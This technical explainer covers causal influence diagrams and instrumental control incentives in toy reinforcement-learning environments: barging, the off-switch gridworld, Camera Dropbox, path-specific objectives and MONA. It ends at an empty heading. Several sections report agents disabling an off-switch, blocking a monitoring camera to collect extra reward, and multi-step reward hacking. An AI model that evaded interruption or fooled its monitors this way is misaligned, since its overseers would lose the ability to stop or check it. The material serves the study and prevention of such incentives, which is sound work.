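The last row roughly models an agent at the start of training. Even if the agent has learned nothing about the second step, barging is already its best first action, because it will take the short way by chance a third of the time.

That would not be true with a smaller payoff. For an agent that picks its second action at random, barging yields (*r* + 1)/3 on average, which exceeds the 1 from taking the long way only if *r* is above 2. At a payoff of 1.5, an agent that acts optimally at the second step has an ICI on the person's position, but one that acts randomly does not. If a trained agent never barged at that payoff, the designer would not know whether it had ever had a reason to, a problem that a payoff of 10 avoids.

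The result also depends on the number of actions. Suppose the model allowed a third action. An agent that barged and still found the person on the path could barge again and collect the 10 one step later. Replacing only the position after the first action would then leave the total unchanged, so the calculation would show no ICI on that position, even though the agent still has to get the person into the river at some point. To capture this, the designer has to replace the person's position at all later steps together, as Farquhar and colleagues do for delicate state. If the person stays on the path throughout, the total falls to 1 and the gap is 9 again.

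### Other ways to have a path but no incentive

The simplest case is a function that ignores one of its inputs, which in a toy environment is probably a coding mistake. If the program gives a reward of 10 for taking the short way without checking where the person is, the agent has no need to barge, even though the designer's diagram has an arrow from the person's position to the reward.

Checking each arrow separately can miss that the incentive is absent. Suppose a recommender's posts can raise the strength of a user's opinion from 1 to at most 3 on a ten-point scale, but clicks increase only once the strength passes 5. Posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, but the system can't gain clicks by changing opinions because it can't raise their strength past 5.

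Effects can also cancel. If the recommender earns reward for clicks on both posts and adverts, and a strong opinion brings two more clicks on posts and two fewer on adverts, the total stays the same. Effects can cancel across users too. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) notes that utility can depend on a variable even when changing that variable leaves expected utility the same. For example, a strong opinion might add two clicks for half of users and remove two for the other half. The average change is then zero, so there is no ICI if the system can't tell the two groups apart. If it can, the designer has to do the calculation separately for each group, and the effects no longer cancel.

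Exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence in the real world, but it's more likely in a toy environment, where designers often choose values like 0, 1 and 10.

Ties between optimal policies are harder to spot. If the barging environment also has a ferry that leaves at the first step and takes the agent to the ice cream for a reward of 10, then barging and taking the ferry are both optimal. The diagram needs no new arrow, since the ferry is just another option for the first action. The agent on the ferry gets 10 wherever the person is standing, so the condition fails for one optimal policy and the model has no ICI. An agent that barges still uses the person's position to get its reward, but the objective doesn't reward barging more than taking the ferry.

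### What the size of the gap means

The gap is the difference that the replacement makes to the agent's expected utility. It can be a misleading measure of the incentive's strength. For example, if taking the ferry yields 9.99 instead of 10, barging becomes the only optimal plan again and the gap returns to 9. Yet an agent that refused to barge could take the ferry and lose only 0.01.

In the original environment, the two figures happen to be the same because the best plan without barging also earns a reward of 1. A designer who wants to know how strong the temptation is in an environment should calculate both. The gap measures how much the agent's chosen plan depends on the variable, while the difference between the best plan and the best harmless plan measures how much reward the agent would give up by behaving well.

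The gap is also a poor way to rank variables. In the original barging model, the person's position, the second action and the reward all have a gap of 9. Replacing the second action "short way" with "long way", for example, cuts the total from 10 to 1. The three gaps add up to 27, more than the agent's total of 10, because they measure the same benefit at different points along the same route. So the gaps don't fully make up for the graph's inability to show which of two incentives is stronger.

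Comparing gaps from different environments is meaningful only if the rewards are on the same scale. Multiplying every reward by 100 turns a gap of 9 into a gap of 900 without changing which plan is best.

The sign of the difference also needs checking, as the example of the annoyed users showed. In barging, the total falls when the person stays on the path, so the agent benefits from influencing the person's position.

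The calculation shows that the environment rewards a certain plan, but an agent may still fail to find it, so none of these figures is a prediction that a particular agent will barge. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues expect instrumental goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to make use of them.

### Software for the calculation

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams. The user lists the arrows, marks the decisions and utilities, and supplies the options for each decision and a function or probability table for every other node. The library draws the diagram, finds optimal policies and calculates expected utility, including under an intervention. For diagrams with one decision, it also applies the graphical tests for value of information, response incentives, value of control and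 ICIs.

The library's ICI test uses only the graph. Fox and colleagues listed numerical ICIs as future work, along with the structural causal models these ICIs require and incentives in diagrams with several decisions. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* lists numerical functions for value of information and value of control, but none for ICIs.

This limitation matters for barging. Under the graphical test, the diagram admits an ICI on the person's position, and the value of control is 0. Both results are the same when the reward for the short way is 1 and the incentive has disappeared, so a designer who relied on these two checks could not tell whether the environment had the intended incentive.

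The designer can work around this fairly easily by entering the second action as an ordinary node that follows the fixed rule, setting the first action to "barge", and computing the expected utility with and without the intervention do(position = path). The results should be 10 without it and 1 with it. An ordinary intervention is enough here because the long way leaves the person on the path in every run. If the replacement value varied with chance events that also affected the reward, the designer would need to match the values run by run, which requires a structural model. The designer should also compare all the actions, because ties matter to the definition and the solver's output in Fox and colleagues' example shows only one optimal rule.

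PyCID has had little maintenance in recent years. The latest release on the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page in the Python package index is version 0.8.2. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, that release and the last change to the code both date from September 2023. In August 2025, the project had 14 open issues, and an automated check gave it 0 for maintenance because it found no activity in the previous 90 days. The developers have not archived the project, but they still label it as alpha software.

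Compatibility may be a bigger problem than missing features. PyCID depends on the pgmpy library, and PyCID's developers once had to restrict it to an old version of pgmpy because newer ones caused bugs. In 2021, PyCID's basic class was built on pgmpy's BayesianModel class, which pgmpy has since removed, according to the change log on Safety CLI. Anyone installing PyCID now should first run PyCID's own tests with their version of pgmpy. For an environment as small as barging, it is probably easier to write a short script that lists every combination of actions and positions and calculates the ICI directly.

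## Checking that the environment contains no other incentive

An environment with the intended incentive can still be a poor test if the agent has another reason to take the bad action. To rule this out, a designer has to list what the agent should be able to gain from and check the list against the environment's code and the training algorithm.

### A written specification

The format below is a synthesis of ideas from the papers on causal incentives, not an established standard. It has four entries:

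- The intended variable is the one that the environment should give the agent a reason to control.
- Task variables are those the agent may properly control in order to do its job, including the reward itself.
- Excluded variables are those the agent must have no reason to control.
- Missing paths are the arrows or chains of arrows that the diagram must not contain, because they would give the agent a reason to control an excluded variable.

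For the first action in the barging environment, the entries could look like this:

| Entry | Barging environment |
|---|---|
| Intended variable | The person's position |
| Task variables | The second action, whether the episode is over, the reward |
| Excluded variables | The person's distress, the limit of two actions |
| Missing paths | From the person's distress to the reward; from either action to the limit |

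The designer has to leave out a different path for each of the two excluded variables. Barging presumably distresses the person, so the reward must not depend on that distress. The reward does depend on the limit, since an agent with only one action could never collect the 10, so no action may change the limit. The path test then rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on either variable, whatever the numbers are.

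The path test always flags the utility node as well as the intended variable, so no useful environment could meet the simpler requirement that only one variable be flagged. The number of flagged variables also depends on how finely the designer divides the environment into variables. Splitting "position" into "falling" and "in the river", for example, would add a flagged node without changing the environment.

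"One incentive only" should therefore mean that the agent benefits from the bad action only because of its effect on the intended variable. Other variables can be flagged as long as they don't give the agent a separate reason to take the bad action.

The diagram can't always show whether the environment contains another incentive. In barging, the arrow from the first action to the reward has to stay because taking the long way gives a reward of 1 immediately. The same arrow would be there if the designer also gave a point for every push. Comparing total rewards with the person held on the path distinguishes the two cases. As the environment stands, all three first actions earn a total of 1, so barging has no advantage of its own. If each push also earned a point, barging would earn 2.

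### Deriving the diagram from the code

A designer who draws the diagram from memory will tend to draw the environment they meant to build. It is safer to work from the program:

1. Make a node for every variable that the program stores, at every time step.
2. For each function that sets a variable, draw an arrow from everything the function reads.
3. Find the function that produces the agent's observations, and draw an information link from each observation to the action that follows it.
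4. Mark the quantity that the training algorithm maximises as the utility.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) states the second step as a formal rule: a variable that isn't a decision gets an arrow from each argument of its function. In a program, the arguments include any global variables, counters and random number generator state that the function reads, even if they aren't in its argument list. If the function reads a value but never uses it, leaving that arrow in may cause a false alarm but cannot hide a path.

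A barging program would store the person's position and a flag for whether the episode is over. Giving each step its own reward, and leaving out the starting values because they never vary, produces seven arrows:

- From the first action to the first reward, the position and the flag.
- From the position to the second action, as an information link.
- From the position, the flag and the second action to the second reward.

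The earlier diagram with five arrows had no node for the flag that records whether the episode is over, because it merged the flag and the two rewards into the total reward. The fuller diagram shows another instrumental control incentive (ICI), this one on the flag. An agent that barges gets 10, but it would get 0 if the episode were already over, as it is after the agent takes the long way. The agent therefore benefits from keeping the episode open. This gives it no special reason to barge, since trying the blocked short way also keeps the episode open, so the flag can safely be listed among the task variables.

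### Merging and omitting variables

Merging two variables can create a path that doesn't exist in the environment. Suppose a recommender's posts can affect a user's opinions but not their free time, while clicks depend on the posts' quality and the user's free time but not on the user's opinions. If the designer merges opinions and free time into one node called "the user's state", the diagram has the path posts → user's state → clicks, and the path test would show a possible incentive to change the user. Many diagrams of reinforcement learning use one node for the entire state of the world at each step, which has the same effect on a larger scale.

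Such false alarms waste time, but leaving a variable out is more dangerous because it can hide a real path. In the off-switch environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al.), for example, an agent has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, which then has to stay there until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by going out of its way to step on a button. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

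*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the environment and lists the direct route as 8 steps and the route via the button as 12. An uninterrupted agent gets 50 − 8 = 42 points on the direct route and 50 − 12 = 38 via the button. An interrupted agent loses one point on each of 100 steps, for a total of −100. The direct route's average is ½ × 42 + ½ × (−100) = −29, so an agent that maximises reward presses the button.

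The agent may disable its off-switch to stop losing points sooner, rather than to reach the goal. Suppose that reaching the goal ended the episode without earning any points. The direct route would average ½ × (−8) + ½ × (−100) = −54 points and the button route would score −12, so the agent would still press the button. This incentive follows the path action → button → time at which the episode ends → reward, which a diagram without a timer doesn't show.

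The designer could remove this path by ending the episode as soon as the agent is interrupted. If the goal were worth 50 points, the button route would still score higher than the direct route, with 38 points against at most 21. If the goal were worth nothing, the agent would lose at most 8 points on the direct route and would have no reason to press the button.

Random number generation can also create a path that the diagram omits. Many programs draw all their random numbers from one sequence, set by a starting number called a seed. If every step uses up one number, walking an extra step changes which number decides the interruption. In an environment that restarts with the same seed, an agent could learn that a short delay keeps it from being interrupted. The path runs from the action through the position in the sequence to the interruption, but a diagram that shows the interruption as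 an independent coin toss has no arrow into it.

A shared seed may also let the agent predict whether it will be interrupted, if the seed determines both the interruption and something the agent can see, such as the colour of a wall. Leike and colleagues warn that their safety score for this environment can fail if the agent knows this in advance. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) requires independent chance terms, so a shared seed needs its own node.

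Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that the designer knows how to measure and set. Each variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition. For example, "the person is on the path" and "the person is in the river" should be two values of one variable, because as separate variables they could not both be set to "true".

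### Why matching the data is not enough

Running an environment many times and comparing the results with a diagram's predictions may not show whether the diagram is correct. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) compares two diagrams that give the same joint distribution under every policy, so both predict each combination of values equally often. In the first diagram, a variable *X* affects the utility through an arrow that the second lacks. Only the first admits value of control and an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on *X*.

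Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1, *X* copies the choice, and the utility copies *X*. In a second environment, *X* still copies the choice, but the utility copies the choice directly. All three numbers are always equal in both environments, however the agent behaves, so you can't tell from a log of the agent's runs which environment it was in. To find out, someone has to set *X* to 0 while the agent chooses 1. The utility is then 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second.

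Everitt and colleagues' other pair of diagrams differs only in the direction of one arrow. Both diagrams again predict the same data, but only the one with the correct arrow shows that a variable can have a response incentive or positive value of control. Earlier researchers on influence diagrams accepted both members of each pair as causal, so Everitt and colleagues need a stricter standard, in which the arrows match the environment's full causal structure.

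### Testing the arrows

Kenton and colleagues describe a direct method, leave-one-out causal discovery, for finding the arrows. To test for an arrow from *W* to *V*, the experimenter fixes every variable except *V* and then changes only *W*. If the distribution of *V* changes for at least one setting of the other variables, there is an arrow. The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair of variables.

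It's important to try every value of a variable before concluding that an arrow is absent. To test the arrow from the first action to the total reward in barging, a designer could hold the person in the river constant and keep the second action at "short way". Changing the first action from "short way" to "barge" leaves the reward at 10, which suggests that there is no arrow. But changing it to "long way" lowers the reward to 1, so the arrow exists.

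The number of tests grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten two-valued variables, each pair has 2⁸ = 256 settings of the other variables. Kenton and colleagues point out that more efficient methods exist, and a designer with access to the code can usually find the arrows by reading it and use tests only to confirm them. If an arrow in the diagram has no effect in any test, the function probably ignores that input. It is more serious if a test shows an effect where the diagram has no arrow, because the designer has overlooked something the program reads.

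### Finding the decisions and the utilities

These tests establish which variables affect which, but not which of them an agent chooses or what it is trying to achieve. Kenton and colleagues also propose a method for identifying those choices and goals. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

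Their method pairs each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that produces it. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the probability of slipping, the mechanism of its reward is the rule for placing the cheese, and the mechanism of its choice is its policy.

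Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it's on the right a tenth of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left. So there is an arrow from the mechanism of the reward to the mechanism of the choice.

Intervening on a mechanism, such as the rule for placing the cheese, affects every episode, so the mouse can learn a new policy. Putting the cheese on the left in one episode intervenes only on an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. For a reinforcement learning agent, intervening on a mechanism means changing the environment's code and retraining the agent. Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as the agent, because a finished policy with fixed parameters generally won't adapt.

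The mouse's policy also responds to the ice, since a mouse that usually slipped would do better to aim away from the cheese. To distinguish what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it, the experimenter cuts variables off from their effects and repeats the test:

- If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice. Its position was only a means to an end.
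- The reward has no further effects to cut off, and the mouse still adapts to changes in the rule for placing the cheese. It wants the reward for its own sake.
- If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, the mouse stops adapting to the cheese as well. Its choice was responding to its consequences.

An arrow from one variable's mechanism to another's is terminal if the response persists when the first variable's effects are removed but disappears when the second variable's effects are removed. A variable is a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a decision if a terminal arrow enters it. In the mouse example, the method correctly identifies the reward as the utility and the left-or-right choice as the decision.

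Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. The decisions and utilities of each agent are connected to one another and separate from those of other agents.
2. Agents behave optimally in every situation, after every change to the mechanisms.
3. An agent with several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order.
4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of later consequences.
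5. The experimenter can replace the rule for any variable with any deterministic function of its inputs.

They regard the first assumption as the most restrictive, since it excludes cases such as a human and a robot with the same utility. In practice, the second assumption is probably harder to meet. If training stops early or gets stuck, the policy may stay the same even though the agent's incentives have changed, and the experimenter will miss an arrow in the diagram.

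The results also depend on which variables the diagram includes. In one of their examples, an engineer draws a blueprint, someone uses it to build a thermometer, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness makes the thermometer the utility. A designer who leaves the reward out of a toy environment's diagram may likewise mistake a means to the reward for the agent's goal.

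### Functions that depend on other functions

Mechanism variables also clarify why rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks works only if the predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions on clicks. Kenton and colleagues consider a click predictor that would include this effect because it is trained on past users. If users reacted differently to posts, the predictor would change, and so would the recommender's best policy. The recommender would then be adapting to how its posts influence people, which Kenton and colleagues count as a sign that it influences them on purpose.

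The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not the designers trained the predictor in this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if no mechanism depends on another, except the mechanisms of decisions. A gridworld with fixed, handwritten rules meets this condition, but an environment with a learned reward model might not. The specification should therefore list every component fitted to data and the source of that data.

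### What the training algorithm maximises

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the off-switch environment. A2C learned to disable the switch, but Rainbow did not. Because both agents trained in the same environment, a diagram drawn from its code alone can't explain the difference.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) provide a likely explanation in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They extend the standard model of reinforcement learning with a function that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the agent's policy and the current state, so something can override the agent's choice. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. It covers interruptions by a supervisor, faulty motors, and limits on what a robot may do.

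They then compare what different training objectives lead an agent to do about the overrides. For the off-switch environment, the difference comes down to how the agent values the direct route:

| Objective | Example | Direct route | By way of the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total reward received | Evolution strategies | −29 | 38 |
| Assume that the best action will follow each step | Q-learning | 42 | 38 |

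Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. Policies that press the button earn more, so these methods favor disabling the switch. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best action available next. On the interruption tile, the best next action is to walk on, and Q-learning uses the value of doing so even if the agent was held in place. It therefore values the direct route as if nobody ever interrupted the agent.

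Langlois and Everitt prove in general that a policy satisfies Q-learning's objective in an environment with overrides exactly when it is optimal in the same environment without them. The diagram of what Q-learning optimises therefore has no path by which the agent could gain from disabling an override. The diagram for maximising total reward has such a path, and it also allows a second incentive to choose actions, or even an internal structure, that won't trigger the override.

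The same property keeps Q-learning agents from learning to avoid harm in other settings. For example, an agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own motors.

The result holds only if the algorithm learns from the action that was carried out. If the agent tries to walk on and "walk on" is recorded followed by no movement, the algorithm attributes being stuck to the tile. Q-learning would then take the interruptions into account and have the same reason to press the button as any other method. The designer therefore has to check which action the environment reports to the learner.

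Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not explain such differences, contrary to what earlier researchers believed. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning is off-policy. Sarsa has two natural versions for environments with overrides. The version that evaluates the next action its policy would have chosen ends up ignoring overrides, as Q-learning does, while the version that evaluates the action that was carried out can have an incentive to avoid them.

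Rainbow extends a deep Q-learning algorithm, so its behaviour fits this account. But A2C and Rainbow differ in many other ways, so a comparison of two agents from 2017 can't show which difference mattered. The theorem is stronger evidence, and Langlois and Everitt report that their own experiments agree with it.

The utility node should represent the objective of the whole training process. A2C is an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates the value of each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues show that a diagram with only the critic as an agent has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world or the reward, because the critic is trained only to make accurate estimates. Yet the system as a whole is trying to influence both. They get the correct answer from a coarser diagram, in which a single agent chooses actions that affect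 the state and so the reward. Their result also suggests how to settle Christiano's puzzle about Q-learning, where two ways of drawing the agent gave different incentives.

Kenton and colleagues also correct Langlois and Everitt's diagram. The original shows the policy as a decision with an information link from the override rule, which a reader could take to mean that the agent sees each override before it acts. The corrected diagram makes each action a decision, followed by a node for the action as carried out. The override rule influences the policy through training, so that influence appears only among the mechanisms.

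The utility node is also harder to choose when the agent is a language model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* uses the off-switch task to test whether a model stays indifferent to interruptions. If the model was not trained on the gridworld's reward, making that reward the utility node assumes that the model interprets the task as maximising it. The diagram then shows what a reward maximiser would gain by pressing the button, but the model may not be maximising reward.

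### Environments that change over time

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams are poorly suited to representing causal relationships that change. In the off-switch environment, the tile can stop the agent only until the agent presses the button. The diagram still needs an arrow from the tile to the interruption at every step, and the function that determines the interruption has to cancel the tile's effect once the button is pressed. The path test therefore can't show that the tile has become harmless. The diagram is also very large. With one node per step for each of the agent's position, the button, the interruption and the timer, it has 400 nodes over 100 steps.

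Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, make the diagram more compact by drawing a single period and adding a rule for which values at the end of one period become the starting values of the next. For the off-switch, the four variables would carry over. A designer can draw these links as arrows and follow them around as many times as needed, since every path in the full diagram corresponds to a route through the compact one.

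Listing what carries over from one period to the next can reveal a forgotten path. Benthall and Lujan give the example of a consumer who decides how much to spend in each of two periods. Spending in the first period leaves less money for the second. If the consumer also forms habits, spending in the first period makes the same amount of spending less satisfying in the second. A model that carried over only the savings would omit the effect of habit.

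Their models can also include rules about which actions are available and a discount factor for future rewards that varies with the situation. A discount factor of zero could represent the end of an episode. The models also represent memory explicitly, and the agent can choose how accurately to remember, subject to a penalty. This would suit a toy environment in which an agent keeps notes, because the diagram would show the path from its actions through the notes to later rewards.

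So far the framework covers only one agent. Benthall and Lujan use it to build and solve models but don't define tests for incentives. A designer would still have to apply the path test to one decision at a time. The framework also repeats the same diagram in every period, so it doesn't handle changing relationships. An agent that can create files or start new programs may add variables that a list drawn up in advance would miss.

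## Matched versions that remove one causal path

Checking the code can rule out rival paths, but it can't prove that a trained agent took the bad action because of the intended path. To test that, a designer can build a second version of the environment without one arrow of the intended path, predict the best policy in each version, and train agents in both. If agents take the bad action only in the version with the path, the path is very probably the cause.

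### Removing an arrow from the environment

In the barging environment, the matched version removes the arrow from the person's position to the reward. The reward function can then no longer depend on that position, so the designer must decide whether the short way is always blocked or always open.

Either way, with the original payoffs, the agent neither gains nor loses by barging. Subtracting 0.1 for every action, as before, breaks the tie and gives a clear prediction for each version:

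| Version | Best total with barging | Best total without barging | Predicted first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 0.9 | Barge |
| Short way always blocked | 0.8 | 0.9 | Take the long way |
| Short way always open | 9.8 | 9.9 | Take the short way |

Each matched version has a drawback. When the short way is always blocked, the agent never receives a large reward, so this version differs from the original in the size of the rewards as well as in the missing arrow. When the short way is always open, the agent finds the reward of 10 almost immediately and has little reason to try anything else. The environment is small enough that both versions are easy to run.

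With the arrow removed, the path first action → position → second action → reward remains because the agent still sees where the person is, so the path test still flags the position. The calculation shows that the first action can't affect the reward through this path if the agent acts optimally at the second step, because its best second action no longer depends on the position. Hiding the position would also remove the path, but then the two versions would differ in what the agent sees as well.

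The training algorithm, the amount of training and the observations should be the same in both versions. The designer should also train several agents in each, since a single run can go wrong by chance. There are four possible outcomes:

| With the path | Without the path | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Barges | Does not barge | The path causes the barging, as predicted |
| Barges | Barges | The barging has at least one other cause, such as a rival path or unfinished training |
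| Does not barge | Does not barge | The agent never found the plan, or something discourages it |
| Does not barge | Barges | The model or the code is wrong, or the change created a new incentive |

If agents barge in both versions of the environment but more often in the original, the removed path may explain the difference, and another cause may explain the rest of the barging. If they barge in neither version, the designer can start training from a policy that already barges. If the agent then keeps barging in the original version, agents failed to barge there earlier only because they had not discovered the plan.

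### Removing the arrow from the objective

A designer can also leave the environment alone and change what training rewards. The person still blocks the short way, and barging still opens it, but the training signal leaves out whatever the agent gains by moving the person. This version tests whether a training method can stop the barging. To test why an ordinary agent barges, the designer would change the environment instead.

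The method that Farquhar and colleagues built the barging environment to demonstrate, the path-specific objective, works in this way:

1. Choose the variable that the agent should not use as a means. In barging, this is the person's position at every later step.
2. Choose a default action, and assume a policy for the agent's later actions.
3. Work out what values the variable would take if the agent took the default action.
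4. For each action the agent could take, calculate the total reward with those default values in place of the ones that the action would really produce.
5. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest result.

The agent maximises 𝒰<sub>π, **Z**<sub>ā</sub>, *a*</sub>, the total utility if it takes action *a* and then follows policy π, while the chosen variables **Z** take the values they would have had under the default action ā. The test for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) makes a similar replacement to check whether the total changes. Here the agent's goal is the total after the replacement, so an action's benefits count only if they reach the reward by routes other than its effect on **Z**.

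The default values must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action, or the incentive would return. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get them. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its current value. The proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks is an example of the last option, because it freezes a model of the user's preferences.

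The barging agent also uses the last option. While the person is on the path, its objective is calculated as if they will stay there, so the short way earns nothing even after a push, and the long way earns 1. Pushing the person and then taking the long way also earns 1, so the small penalty per action is needed here too, to break the tie.

A badly chosen default can undo the method's benefit. If the default action were to barge, the objective would treat the person as being in the river from the second step on. Any first action except the long way would then score 10, so the agent would have no reason to avoid pushing the person.

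### Which diagram describes the agent's incentives

Training made the path-specific agent optimal for a modified model in which no arrow leads from its actions to the person's position. The environment it runs in still contains the path first action → position → reward, but the agent is not optimal for that model. Applying the path test to the environment's diagram would therefore wrongly suggest that the agent might have an incentive to move the person.

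Farquhar and colleagues therefore insist that incentives must be read from the model in which the agent is optimal. The modified diagram has no directed path from the action to the position, so there can be no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the position, whatever the payoffs. Q-learning is indifferent to the off-switch for the same reason. A report on a toy environment therefore needs a diagram for each training objective.

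### How the barging agents behaved

Farquhar and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with two path-specific agents, one of which took a random action 10% of the time. They also scored all three with a penalty of 11 for barging. This penalty represents what the designers really want, and the agents never saw it in training.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
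| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long way, but uses the short way after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The 1.43 can be reproduced if the random choices fall equally on the two actions that have any effect. With the person on the path, these actions are taking the long way and barging, so the agent barges by accident in 5% of episodes. In those episodes, it then tries to take the short way and succeeds 95% of the time, for an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55. The overall average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9.55 ≈ 1.43.

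After an accidental push puts the person in the river, the objective holds their position at its current value, "river", so the short way scores 10 and the agent takes it. The agent takes advantage of the change in position but never acts in order to cause it. The diagram still has the information link from the position to the second action, but the agent's objective leaves out the first action's effect on the position.

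A designer who counts trips along the short route would wrongly flag the third agent in about one episode in twenty. It is better to record which actions were random and count only the deliberate pushes. The third agent should make none, while an ordinary agent with the same randomness would push in about 95% of episodes.

The designers may also want the agent to respond. If it still avoided the short way after an accident, the person would be just as wet and the ice cream would melt too. With the penalty included, such an agent would average about 0.45 instead of 0.9.

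These results follow almost directly from the payoffs, so they illustrate the mathematics but are weak evidence about how a large neural network would behave. Farquhar and colleagues also admit that a penalty for barging would have worked in a case this simple. Their method is meant for delicate state, where nobody can write down the right penalty.

The method removes the motive for harm but does not prevent accidents. In the version with random actions, the person still ends up in the river in 5% of episodes. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and they consider their method safe only for stable parts. They know of no general way to prove stability.

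### Ignoring all later rewards

Path-specific objectives require the designer to know in advance which variable the agent might misuse, but MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) does not. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues train each action only on the current step's reward plus an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a combination of steps that would not have worked separately. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, so training can reinforce an action that sets up a hack. MONA gives an action no credit for later rewards.

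The paper draws a causal influence diagram for each method. In the ordinary diagram, every later reward is a utility node, and directed paths run from the current action through each later state to those rewards. MONA's diagram also includes the later states and rewards, but those rewards are not utility nodes for the current action. The path test therefore rules out an ICI on any later state or reward.

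Farquhar and colleagues also state that the ordinary agent *has* an ICI on all the later states and rewards, but the theorem they rely on shows only that the diagram admits one.

Both methods change the objective, but they remove different effects of the action from it. A path-specific objective leaves out the action's influence on one variable but still counts later rewards that the action brings about in other ways. MONA leaves out all later rewards, including those the designers would have been happy for the agent to pursue, so the overseer's approval has to make up for their loss.

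### From Armstrong's robot to Camera Dropbox

One of MONA's three environments, a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, is based on Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015). Armstrong was following a suggestion from Jaan Tallinn, who wanted a model that avoided loaded words such as "autonomy" and "consciousness".

In Armstrong's model, a robot pushes blocks into a hole. The designers want one block in the hole, so a second program monitors it through a camera and switches the robot off when it detects a block there. But each block registers with a probability of only 0.99, so the robot can make its reward more certain by adding more. To avoid being switched off before it does, the robot can block the camera with one block, push the others into the hole, and then push in the one blocking the camera.

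In this model, the scheme raises the robot's expected reward by only about 0.01, because one block gives the reward with probability 0.99 and six blocks give it with near certainty. Armstrong also gives each step a small penalty but doesn't specify its size. If the scheme took 40 extra steps, any penalty above 0.00025 per step would outweigh this gain without changing the diagram.

Later demonstrations did produce the behaviour. According to *AI Risk Demos*, on the writer Gwern's website, an agent that learned by trial and error found the trick after perhaps 100,000 attempts, and an agent that plans ahead could find it without trying it first. In Armstrong's own *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, the robot blocks the camera and pushes in every box once its planning depth reaches 20. But a commenter who experimented with the demo recalled that the best plan under its rules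 was exactly what the designers wanted. The report is unverified, but the arithmetic above shows how easily this could happen.

Camera Dropbox makes the incentive much larger. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes, earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and loses 0.01 per step. The camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra steps reduce the total reward by at most 0.5, and delivering the second box always increases the total if the agent has time to do it.

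### MONA's results in the gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of future reward the agent took into account. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it increasingly learned to block the camera. When they required two or three boxes to block the view, the agent could plan further ahead before it started blocking the camera. This strongly supports the diagram's prediction, because the agent blocked the camera only when its horizon was long enough for doing so to earn more reward.

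They ran a second comparison with neural networks, which Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed using the released data. At the end of training, the two kinds of agent behaved as follows:

| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The gap is striking, but this pair is less closely matched than the one with varying horizons. As Heath describes it, the ordinary agent learned only from the environment's reward, while the MONA agent also received approval based on a policy that does the task properly. That approval could have kept the MONA agent from learning the trick.

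Farquhar and colleagues tested this possibility by starting MONA from a policy that always cheated. The agent stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it needed from scratch. Since it already knew how to cheat, a lack of exploration can't explain why it stopped.

### Two environments for language models

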